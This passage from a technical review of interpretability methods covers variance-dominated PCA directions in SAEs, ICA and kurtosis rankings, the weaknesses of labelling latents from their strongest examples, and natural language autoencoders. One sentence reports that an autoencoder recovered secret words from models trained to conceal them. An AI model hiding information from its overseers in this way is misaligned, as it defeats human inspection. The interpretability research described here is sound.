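Delisle and Tan propose subtracting PC1 before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models. The method therefore helps mainly by changing which latents rank highest.

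For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking the latents that point noticeably towards PC1, which are less than 4% of the total. The top 50 of the remaining latents recurred at rates of 77.5% to 96%. They also have smaller effects. In GPT-2, removing one did about an eighth as much damage, on average, as removing one of the original top 50.

A small editing test suggests that the filtered list is more useful than the original. The researchers picked five latents from each top-50 list and tried to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing only those five. In Pythia-1.4B, changing latents from the original list never switched the verb, while changing latents from the filtered list switched it 32% of the time. In GPT-2, the filtered list's success rate was only 9%, so a latent that recurs does not necessarily control a given behaviour.

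The problem did not arise in the two Gemma models, where PC1 holds 69% to 78% of the variance, or in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds 11% and 96% of the top latents recurred. Penalising the size of the activations prevents it, because tilted latents need larger activations to rebuild the same signal. SAEs trained with the older penalty of this kind had recurrence rates of 95% to 100% in every model tested.

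PC1's share of the variance also depends on which tokens are included. Leaving out the first token of each text cut it from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, though in Qwen it stayed at 99.7%. The share is also smaller in longer texts. For one published Pythia-160M dictionary, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance in 128-token stretches and 33% in 2,049-token stretches. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on passages of at most 128 tokens, which probably makes the problem look worse than it would in SAEs trained on long documents. Several published dictionaries largely avoid the problem through normalisation or by excluding special tokens.

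### When variance is a fair guide

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) compares the variance along directions in activation space with their effect on the output in six models. In GPT-2's final layer, two directions hold 90% of the variance, but removing the variation along them did no harm. (The direction of highest variance did matter in the middle layers, probably because later attention heads still use it, whereas no attention heads follow the final layer.) Pushing the activations along the eight directions of highest variance changed the predictions only about a fifth as much as pushing them along random directions.

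The rest of the variance ranking can still be useful. Quemy also kept only 32 of GPT-2's 768 directions and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity rose from 29 to 269 with the 32 directions of highest variance, to 226 or 236 with 32 chosen by their effect on the output, and to about 29,000 with 32 random directions. Ranking by variance was therefore nearly as good as ranking by effect, and most of the harm came from keeping so few directions. This may also explain much of a larger increase reported by Salfati, who kept about 95% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers and saw perplexity rise from 47 to 3,441, because that 95% came from only eight directions.

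In the final layers of Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, where no direction dominates, the 32 directions with the highest variance did slightly better than those chosen by their effect on the output scores. In such layers, variance is a fair guide for preserving a model's average performance on ordinary text.

However, an average reveals little about rare cases. Quemy found that 34% of GPT-2's predictions survived compression to eight dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128. The predictions that needed more dimensions mostly involved rare tokens. The compression was designed to preserve the model's predictions, so even a method that takes the output into account loses rare tokens first.

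Before relying on variance, researchers should check how much of it lies on the first principal component, with and without the first token of each text. If one component dominates, neither the variance explained nor the top of an ablation ranking can be trusted without further checks. Otherwise, a high rank is reasonable evidence that a direction matters on ordinary text, but a low rank is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, especially for a feature that is rare, complex or learned late in training.

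## What does a search for unusual distributions find?

Researchers can rescale all directions to the same variance and rank them by how little their values look like a normal distribution, instead of ranking them by variance. In language models, this search mostly returns directions that people can describe, and the highest-ranked ones nearly always respond to a single word or a short phrase.

### Projection pursuit and its two ends

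Statisticians have searched for unusual distributions since the 1970s under the name projection pursuit. They project the data onto many lines and keep those along which the values look most interesting, which usually means least like a normal distribution. Independent component analysis (ICA) is closely related. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, group it with PCA and other methods that re-express data as weighted sums of the original variables.

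Non-normality helps identify individual features because mixtures of independent features tend to look normal. In an earlier paper, Hyvärinen and Oja note two properties of kurtosis in its unscaled form: the kurtosis of a sum of independent signals is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a signal by *c* multiplies its kurtosis by *c⁴*. Suppose 100 independent features each have variance 1 and an excess kurtosis of 95, the noise-free value for the 1% mechanism in the worked example. A direction that mixes them equally gives each a weight of 1/10. Its variance is still 1, but its excess kurtosis is only 100 × 95/10,000 = 0.95, compared with 95 for a direction that follows just one feature.

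A distribution can also depart from normal by having low kurtosis. In *Eigenvectors of a kurtosis matrix as interesting directions to reveal cluster structure*, Peña, Prieto and Viladomat (2010) explain why minimising kurtosis finds balanced clusters, while maximising it finds outliers and small clusters. They treat kurtosis as a measure of how much the squared distances from the mean vary. If the data form two equal and well-separated clusters, every value is about one standard deviation from the mean, so the squared distances hardly vary and kurtosis is close to its minimum. A few outliers make the squared distances vary greatly, which raises kurtosis.

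Peña and Prieto therefore search for the directions with the highest and the lowest kurtosis. In simulations with two clusters in 30 dimensions, the direction with the most unusual kurtosis was 25 degrees away from the direction that best separates the clusters when there were 100 observations per dimension, and 5 degrees away when there were 5,000. A million tokens gives about 1,300 observations per dimension in GPT-2 Small.

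### How independent component analysis works

ICA treats each activation vector as a weighted sum of independent signals and tries to recover the signals in three steps.

1. **Centre.** Subtract the average activation vector.
2. **Whiten.** Find the principal components and divide the values along each one by their standard deviation. If the variances are 90, 8 and 2, this means dividing by about 9.5, 2.8 and 1.4. Every direction now has a variance of 1, so a direction that held 99% of the variance has lost its advantage.
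3. **Rotate.** Turn the axes until the values along them are as far from normal as possible. Any change other than a rotation or reflection would undo the whitening.

ICA provably recovers the signals if they are independent and non-normal and there are no more of them than dimensions. Barez and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold in language models. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, and the features may not be independent. For example, legal topics and formal language tend to occur together. ICA can return at most 768 components for a layer of GPT-2 Small, however many features the layer represents.

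### ICA Lens

Early studies found ICA components no easier to interpret than SAE latents. Liu and Han attribute this to standard ICA software, which rejects a whole layer if one component fails to converge. With a million activations, only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed. Scaling each activation vector to length one raised the number to 8, and accepting layers in which 95% of components had converged raised it to 10. For the remaining layers, Liu and Han halved the number of components until the fit succeeded.

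They applied this procedure to GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer from documents of up to 1,024 tokens. They also analysed the models' embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the model takes context into account.

The activations were close to normal along random directions. SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest in all three models. The ICA result is unsurprising, because ICA searches for non-normal directions. The SAE result is better evidence that non-normality and interpretable features occur together, since nobody trained the SAEs to produce high kurtosis.

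To test whether people could understand the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model. Expert annotators proposed a label for each and wrote prompts that should or should not activate it. One component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 in a sentence about fighting a dragon and 0.2 in a sentence with similar grammar about leaving before dinner. The annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence, while 8 remained unclear. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

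These success rates are high, but the annotators did not label SAE latents or random directions in the same way, so there is no baseline to compare them with. The second expert also knew the label under test. The audit covers only the components ICA returned, so it measures the share of those components that are usable, not the share of the model's features that ICA found.

Liu and Han then compared ICA with other methods on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. One test trains a classifier on only the few features that best separate texts about a topic from other texts. ICA did about as well as public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. Another test removes the features most associated with a topic and checks whether this harms the classifier for that topic more than classifiers for other topics. ICA did better than SAEs when the test removed few features, but SAEs caught up as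 the number grew. Liu and Han warn that this test is sensitive to its settings.

The results suggest that non-normality is a better guide than variance to concepts, such as "world news", that a researcher can name in advance and that are common enough to supply training examples. The results do not cover rare mechanisms.

ICA and SAEs often find different directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE latent with the most similar direction. In the audited sample, the median cosine similarity was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model, well below the 0.7 that Delisle and Tan required for a match between two SAEs. In each model, the component with the poorest match had a similarity of 0.10 or less, and its nearest latent was inactive on the token where the component was strongest. One of these components was confidently labeled "Water, Removed". The SAE may still represent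 water with a combination of latents, so a poor match does not prove that it missed the concept.

### High kurtosis favours local patterns

Some ICA components respond to a single word, while others depend on earlier text. To measure how much text each component needs, Liu and Han took about 20 strong examples of it and reran the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11. They stopped when the component was again among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. The average number of tokens needed is the component's effective receptive field.

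Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han suggest that this explains an earlier finding that features with high kurtosis get better scores for automated descriptions. In their account, if one word triggers a component, its top examples all show that word, so it is easy to label. They present this as a correlation and do not claim to have demonstrated a cause.

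In the audit data, the bias is strong at the top of a ranking. Nineteen of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis above 100. Of these, 16 were labelled as words, one as a word fragment, one as a short phrase and one as a memorised string of code. The median excess kurtosis was about 45 for word components and 13 for the 15 components that followed a broad topic or genre. None of those 15 exceeded 46.

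Only one of the ten components with the lowest excess kurtosis (1.2 or less) had a confident label, compared with 126 of the other 140. Some of the ten may not reflect real structure, because ICA has to produce a component for every dimension. Others may be real but hard to describe, and kurtosis alone does not distinguish the two cases.

Frequency may explain part of the correlation. A topic can stay active through a whole passage, so it may cover a larger share of tokens than a particular word does. In the worked example, raising the share from 1% to 10% lowers excess kurtosis from 23.5 to 4.1 with no change in the strength of the effect. The memorised string needed more than 11 tokens of context, yet its excess kurtosis was 184, presumably because the string is rare. Liu and Han did not separate the effect of context from that of frequency.

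### Kurtosis across a vocabulary or a set of texts

Other researchers compute kurtosis over something other than activations, which changes what a high value means.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses a neuron's weights for its search and needs no text. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the model's output matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, which measures how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. High kurtosis across these numbers means the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and weakly on the rest.

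The researchers first checked neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

Most neurons mix several concepts, so the researchers' method, ROTATE, tries to separate those concepts. It rotates a neuron's weight vector to raise its kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then hides the tokens responsible for the high value and repeats the search, 50 times in all. The researchers call each resulting direction a channel.

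In a test of the channels, a language model described each one and wrote texts that did or did not match the description. A channel passed if its neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of the SAE latents that best matched the same neurons and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Although ICA succeeds on activations, it did no better than chance when applied to the weights.

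ROTATE's score does not depend on how often a neuron fires, so the method is attractive for finding mechanisms that are active as rarely as once in ten million tokens, provided they promote a small group of tokens. A neuron that makes answers more cautious by slightly changing the odds of hundreds of words could score low, and so could one that mainly passes information to later layers. The search is also vulnerable to outliers. The researchers had to exclude "glitch tokens", which the model had barely seen in training, because the search kept settling on their extreme vectors.

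*CRANE* traces the output score for each text back through the network and assigns each neuron a share of it, called the neuron's relevance. It then computes the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance across texts in one language. Kurtosis is high when a neuron matters a great deal for a few texts and little for the others. The search could therefore miss a neuron that contributed equally to every Vietnamese text, even if the model needed it to understand Vietnamese.

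The researchers use kurtosis only to choose candidate neurons, which they then test by switching them off. In LLaMA2-7B, high kurtosis was a useful filter for Vietnamese but a poor one for Chinese. Switching off the Vietnamese candidates lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 22.3%, though it also lowered accuracy on an English test from 45.8% to 35.2%. Switching off the Chinese candidates lowered Chinese accuracy from 34.7% to 33.1%, a smaller drop than from switching off an equal number of random neurons, which lowered it to 31.7%.

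| Search | One value for each | High kurtosis means | What can score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Token in a text | A few tokens have extreme values | Directions that are active often or have two common states |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | Token in the vocabulary | The neuron strongly affects a few tokens | Neurons with small effects on many tokens |
| *CRANE* | Text in one language | The neuron matters greatly for a few texts | Neurons that matter equally for every text |

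### Can ICA return a switch?

ICA can return a direction with positive or negative kurtosis, because its rotation step searches for both kinds of departure from normality. Liu and Han use FastICA, which computes the average of log cosh(*y*), where *y* is the whitened value. This function grows much more slowly than the fourth power used in kurtosis.

For a normal distribution, the average is 0.375. In the worked example, it is 0.273 for the 1% mechanism and 0.427 for the switch that is on half the time. FastICA can find both because it can settle on a direction where the average is at either a local minimum or a local maximum. The switch's average is about half as far from the normal value as the 1% mechanism's, whereas its excess kurtosis, ignoring the sign, is only about a thirteenth as large. The rare mechanism's average differs from the normal value by only about 0.0002, so there is almost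 nothing for ICA to detect.

Some other versions of ICA handle the two cases explicitly. The algorithm described by Miettinen (2015) repeatedly estimates whether each component has heavier or lighter tails than a normal distribution and chooses its formula accordingly.

One component in the audit, in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, has a negative excess kurtosis of −1.1. The annotators could not label it, and it did not reappear within 11 tokens of context. A balanced switch whose states are 3.4 noise standard deviations apart would have this value, so the component could be a switch. But it could equally be tracking a token's position in the document, because a quantity spread evenly over a range has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. That would also explain why it did not reappear in short excerpts, where every token is near the start.

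Liu and Han chose the audited components at random. If they had ranked the 150 by kurtosis, this one would have come last. Ranking by the absolute value of excess kurtosis would have moved it up only to 143rd, because excess kurtosis cannot fall below −2 but has no upper limit. Peña and Prieto's method compares kurtosis on a logarithmic scale, which would move switches up a little. A perfect, noise-free switch would rank level with a direction whose excess kurtosis is 6, but most of the audited components would still rank above it. To find switches, a researcher would need to check the low-kurtosis end of the list separately.

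### Reading the whole range of a neuron's values

A few researchers have looked beyond high activations. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded neurons' activations on texts with known labels, such as news categories. Within each category, a neuron's activations were roughly normally distributed, but the centre of the distribution often differed between categories. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B had middling activations on stories about computer chips, higher ones on technology stories with a business angle, and lower ones on technology stories that touched on sport or world affairs.

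The researchers then intervened only when a neuron's value was in the range for a chosen category. This reduced the harm to other categories by up to 25 percentage points (up to 14 in Llama) compared with switching the neuron off completely. The ranges therefore matter causally to some extent, although they can overlap.

A ranking by high kurtosis would tend to miss such neurons. If four equally common categories have centres three standard deviations apart, the combined distribution has an excess kurtosis of about −1.1. Haider and colleagues could see the separate ranges because they had labels for the texts. They also chose neurons by their highest activations, so they may have missed some that represent a category through low values.

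A neuron's low values can matter as much as its high ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares each neuron's full distribution of values across seven languages and selects neurons whose distribution for one language or group of languages differs from the rest. Earlier methods count a neuron as active only when its value is positive, but 63% to 72% of the English neurons found by the new method had a negative average on English text. Replacing these neurons' values with averages from other languages clearly damaged the model's predictions of English, while doing the same to the older methods' English neurons had no measurable effect.

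The negative neurons also had a distinct role. When the researchers changed these neurons' values to make Llama-3.1-8B switch from English to another language, the output was in the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the positive neurons. The positive neurons worked better for switches into English, with a success rate of 96% compared with 71% for the negative neurons. The researchers also checked whether the damage to predictions came merely from moving values a long way. Moving random neurons by the same number of standard deviations had about 1% of the effect.

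This method groups the languages into two sets, but it does not assume that a neuron has two states, and it requires a language label for each text. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also relied on language labels. It plotted English, Chinese and Greek activations along directions computed from the average differences between the languages, and found that they fall into separate regions, clearly enough to tell the languages apart by eye.

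*Structural Inference* (2025) found two-peaked distributions without looking for them. It measures how parts of a small model respond to slight changes in the training data. One attention head's responses to the slash character formed two clusters, one of them consisting of slashes in web addresses.

No one appears to have published a systematic search for two-state mechanisms in language models, although such work could exist under another name. Such a search would scan a layer's directions without labels and look specifically for two clusters. A first attempt would take little work, because Liu and Han have released all their fitted components. Researchers could sort these from the lowest kurtosis upwards and plot each one's values to see whether they form two clusters or spread evenly. They would also need to check skewness, because kurtosis can miss two clusters when one holds about 21%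 of the values.

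## What do the strongest examples hide?

Researchers usually decide what a neuron, direction or latent represents by reading its top-activating examples. These are good evidence of what a very high activation means, but not of what weaker activations mean, and the standard tests of a label often don't detect the difference.

### How a latent gets its label

Most automated labelling follows a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2023 for neurons and that others later applied to SAE latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes its steps:

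1. Record activations on a large body of text and keep five 64-token excerpts with the highest ones.
2. Scale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and show them to a language model along with the excerpts. The model writes a description.
3. Give the model only the description and some new excerpts, and ask it to predict the activation on every token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

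The OpenAI team labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more. The method works best when a single word explains all the activations, as it does for many components with high kurtosis. Later teams introduced tests that take less compute. In "detection", the model decides which excerpts activate a latent, and in "fuzzing" it decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.

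First, as in the bank's study, the choice of text and any minimum number of examples exclude some latents. Ranking activations by strength then hides the weaker ones from the model that writes the label. Finally, the choice of test excerpts determines which mistakes can lower the score.

That last choice matters most for rare latents. One version of the OpenAI test used five random excerpts, or 320 tokens. The rare mechanism from the worked example, which is active on one token in 100,000, has about a 0.3% chance of being active in any of them. If it isn't, the actual activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. The other version added five top-activating excerpts, but then almost every nonzero activation in the test comes from the top of the range, as do the examples used to write the label.

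Detection on random text has a similar weakness. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical latent that is active only on Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random test sample will probably contain neither, so a model given the label "Socrates" can get a perfect score by always predicting "inactive". Testing on top examples may not help, because if the latent responds more strongly to Socrates, Los Angeles will be missing from both the examples used to write the label and the test.

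A label can also be too broad. A later OpenAI paper gives the example of a latent that is active only on "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" would score well because it covers every activation, and a small test sample is unlikely to include other uses of "stop" that would expose the error.

### One neuron, several patterns

The worry about top examples goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied a language model Google released in 2018. BERT summarizes each sentence as 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and recorded its value for 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

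On Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described a character pulling something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets that ranked highest along a random direction. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model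 uses a direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different part of that space in each collection. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences at the edge of a region tend to resemble one another even if the direction represents nothing in particular. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. The annotators' averages ranged from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

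A few unusual sentences made the problem worse. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-example slots, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For about 1.6% of the pairs of neurons and common words tested, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, far more than chance would produce. To find these directions, the researchers had to look at the whole range of activations. The ten strongest examples would have been a poor guide, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and those ten may share one that is unrelated to the direction.

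SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons, because a latent that is inactive on most tokens is less likely to activate on an arbitrary cluster of similar inputs. But their scores still depend heavily on the choice of text and examples.

### Scores that depend on the draw

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured that effect on SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. In each experiment they scored roughly 250 latents and changed one thing: the text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the labels, the wording of the labels, or the type of SAE. They used four scores: correlation, detection, fuzzing and "purity", which measures whether high activations occur only on the described concept.

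On Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in correlation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four bodies of text, which hid how much individual latents moved up and down the ranking. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best of 250 latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another by about the 0.4 latents expected by chance, or less. A researcher who picks the ten best-explained latents using one of these scores is therefore studying a nearly random ten.

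Rewording the labels changed the correlation and detection rankings much less, so the instability comes mainly from the examples. Some dependence on text is legitimate, because a latent for legal language should score differently on computer code. But that does not easily explain why the top ten under the correlation score also changed between the Pile and C4, both general collections of mostly web text. The study used one layer per model and one scoring model throughout, so the exact shares of variance may differ in other set-ups.

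The experiments also left many latents without a score. Each body of text was a sample of 320,000 tokens, and requiring ten activating examples removed 51% of the Apertus latents. The rare mechanism would have about three activating examples in a sample of that size, too few to get a score.

### Hidden meanings in the busiest latents

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes a test called DAME that checks a label across the range of activations. The scoring model receives the label and three excerpts, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the latent's range, and has to rank them by activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Labels are limited to 15 words, because a longer one could list several unrelated triggers and still score well.

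A controlled comparison used 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a false one that swapped the high and middle activations. DAME ranked the correct label above the false one for all 80 features. A test that predicts the size of the activation did so for 67, and tests that only check whether the feature is active did so for at most 22. Tests of this last kind can hardly distinguish a label that describes a feature's strong responses from one that describes its middling responses.

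The researchers then applied DAME to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and grouped them by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token. The scoring model ranked all three excerpts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small on average, but it reached about five or six points in two common types of SAE and persisted when the researchers compared latents with similar activation frequencies. Two other types showed no significant gap. So the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction are often somewhat harder to sum up in one short label, which fits the idea that they mix several meanings.

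DAME still relies on top examples, since the labels come from the 20 sequences with the strongest activations. It also drops any latent that is active in fewer than 80 sequences, or one in 20 of the typical sample of 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens. Even the "least dominant" latents in the comparison are therefore common, so the results do not apply to rare mechanisms.

### Sampling the whole range

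One remedy is to show the labelling model weak activations as well as strong ones, as Paulo and colleagues did. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) went further with their CircuitLens method. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate what a block of neurons computes instead of reconstructing its activations. For each latent, they divided the activations into 20 bands and sampled 100 examples, giving extra weight to bands with few activations so that the sample would not miss rare strong ones.

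CircuitLens then traces which earlier latents, and which tokens acting through attention heads, contributed most to each activation, and groups examples with similar causes. A language model labels each group separately and combines the labels into one description. In Gemma-2-2B, latents averaged 1.05 groups in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. A latent with several groups does not always represent several concepts, because the model may detect one concept by different routes and the number of groups depends on the grouping method's settings.

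Grouping by cause helped explain one latent in layer 12, which was active on a mixture of people and things with no obvious theme. The tokens that contributed to its activation were words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggested that the latent responds to things the text has already mentioned. The activations alone, whether strong or weak, could not have shown this.

The evidence for sampling the whole range is less clear. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used 24 million tokens for their full-range sample. They also ran CircuitLens on top examples from 2.3 billion tokens, which produced the best descriptions overall, although the full-range sample remained competitive. Having a hundred times more text apparently helped more than having a better spread of examples. But because both the amount of text and the sampling method changed, the comparison does not show which method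 is better on equal text.

*DECODE* spread its examples too, with five from each quarter of the activation range, and had three experts inspect latents from a 16,384-latent SAE. Of the latents with no coherent pattern, automatic scores alone classed 58% as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. The experts' sessions correctly identified 67% to 87%. One author decided the reference answers with help from a language model, so these figures measure agreement with one careful reader. Overall, the experts did little better than the scores, mainly because a classifier extended their few hundred judgments poorly to thousands of latents.

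One of the experts found an error by comparing two neighbouring latents. The first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the second was active on "state". Each label was accurate when read alone, but the comparison showed that the first latent apparently covered every "sta" word *except* "state". No list of activating examples for the first latent alone could have revealed this exception, because the list would not include "state".

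### When the strongest examples are the right ones

For some purposes, the strongest activations are what a researcher needs. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) started from known concepts, such as "car" in images or "joy" in text, and computed a direction for each. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept had activations above the 98th percentile for unrelated tokens. Yet most images containing a concept had at least one token far above that level.

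The researchers therefore counted a concept as present if any token passed a high threshold. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. This method scored 0.83 on a standard collection of photographs, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly and 0.67 for averaging over all tokens. Detection usually worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's activations. A lower threshold found more of the concept's tokens but let in more noise.

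Goldberg and colleagues also offer an explanation for why the upper end of the distribution stretches away from the rest. Some attention heads both detect a concept and write more of it into the residual stream. A token where the concept is already strong attends more to other strong tokens, so it gains more of the concept than a weak token does. Over several layers, this widens the gap between them.

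This is only a limited defence of top examples. The researchers knew each concept in advance and had labelled data, whereas someone labelling a latent has to infer the concept from the examples. For SAE latents, detection also worked about equally well with a small or a large share of the activations, perhaps because SAE training already removes much of the weak noise.

Templeton and colleagues published a latent as "code error." It responded to a misspelled variable name in a program but not to a misspelling in ordinary prose. Its strongest examples also included division by zero and programs that exit with an error code, which a programmer may intend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the latent is active on 1,000 tokens. The 50 strongest activations all mark errors, and so do 200 of the other 950. An alarm that goes off only for those 50 would always be right, but one that goes off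 for every activation would be right a quarter of the time. Switching the latent off to change how the model handles bugs would also affect 750 unrelated tokens. These counts leave out any errors that don't activate the latent.

### Descriptions without a dictionary

Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, use one model to turn an activation vector into English text and a second model to turn the text back into a vector (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). The text replaces the SAE's list of active latents, so nobody has to label a latent from its top examples. Each text describes one activation, whether strong or weak.

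Selection also happens in the training objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the two models learn to minimise the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, and that researchers judge them by the share of variance explained. Training therefore favours phrases that help to rebuild a large part of the vector. Describing a feature with a small effect on the vector reduces the error only slightly, even if the output of the model being studied depends on that feature, as with the hard feature in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

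Training may include few or no examples of a rare feature. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a standard autoencoder for the model Qwen3-8B that gets 500 rounds of joint training on batches of 256, or at most 128,000 activations. In a sample that size, the bank's audit feature would be active an average of about 0.25 times. The describing model might still put the feature into words, because it starts as a copy of Qwen3-8B, which already has the concept of an auditor. But this training would almost never have rewarded it for doing so.

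Descriptions can also omit information in a consistent pattern. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined activations, as in "king minus man plus woman", and the descriptions mostly named the result but rarely mentioned the subtracted word. The method did better on models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. It recovered the word in most cases by describing the difference between each altered model and its original.

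Researchers also have to choose which tokens to describe. In the experiments on altered models, the most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where few people would think to look. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes four to eight randomly chosen tokens per text to test for knowledge that a model does not state when asked. Random sampling suits a property such as the writer's native language, which may leave traces throughout an essay. But if the audit feature were active on 1% of the tokens in a letter, eight random tokens would include an active one only about 8% of the time.

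## What does a sparsity penalty leave out?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours frequent, strong features, so a rare or weak feature may never get a latent. Training can also distort the latents it does produce, so that a latent contains part of another feature or fails to activate on some examples of its own feature. Features active on a large share of tokens do get latents, despite the penalty on activity.

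### One token through the autoencoder

An SAE processes the activation vector for each token in four steps.

1. **Encode.** Each latent has an encoder direction. The SAE multiplies the vector by this direction, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives the latent's activation.
2. **Keep a few.** Most activations should be zero. Some SAEs rely on a penalty during training to achieve this, while others keep only the *k* largest activations.
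3. **Decode.** Each latent also has a decoder direction. The SAE multiplies each decoder direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.
4. **Score.** During training, the loss is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, plus the penalty.

With L1, the older kind of penalty, the loss is *‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ*, where *x* is the original vector, *x̂* is the rebuilt one, *fᵢ* is the activation of latent *i*, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. Templeton and colleagues multiplied each activation by the length of its decoder vector, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors. They set *λ* to 5, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

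This penalty excludes weak features. Suppose a feature adds an amount *a* along a direction perpendicular to everything else. If its latent has activation *f*, the remaining error is *(a − f)²* and the penalty is *λf*. The total is lowest at *f = a − λ/2*, where it is *(a − λ/2)²* lower than with no latent. If *a* is *λ/2* or less, adding a latent does not lower the total, however common the feature is. With *λ* = 5, this cutoff is 2.5. For comparison, Templeton and colleagues scaled their vectors to a typical length of √*D*, where *D* is the number of dimensions, which would be about 28 in a model with 768 dimensions.

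For stronger features, the latent's activation is too low by *λ/2*, an error called shrinkage. Newer designs avoid it by limiting how many latents are active instead of how large their activations are. TopK SAEs allow a fixed number per token, BatchTopK SAEs allow a fixed average over a batch, and JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold and usually penalise the number of latents that pass it. These designs can still leave out a weak feature, because stronger features use up the limited number of active latents.

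### Why rare features lose

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out which features an SAE should represent when it has too few latents for all of them. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature, that its decoder direction lies within the space that feature occupies, and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. The loss on a token is then the sum of the losses for its features.

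If feature *i* is active on a share *pᵢ* of tokens and has *nᵢ* latents, the average loss is *Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)*, where *Lᵢ(nᵢ)* is the lowest loss that *nᵢ* latents can achieve on a token where the feature is active. Training then amounts to dividing *N* latents among the features to minimize this sum.

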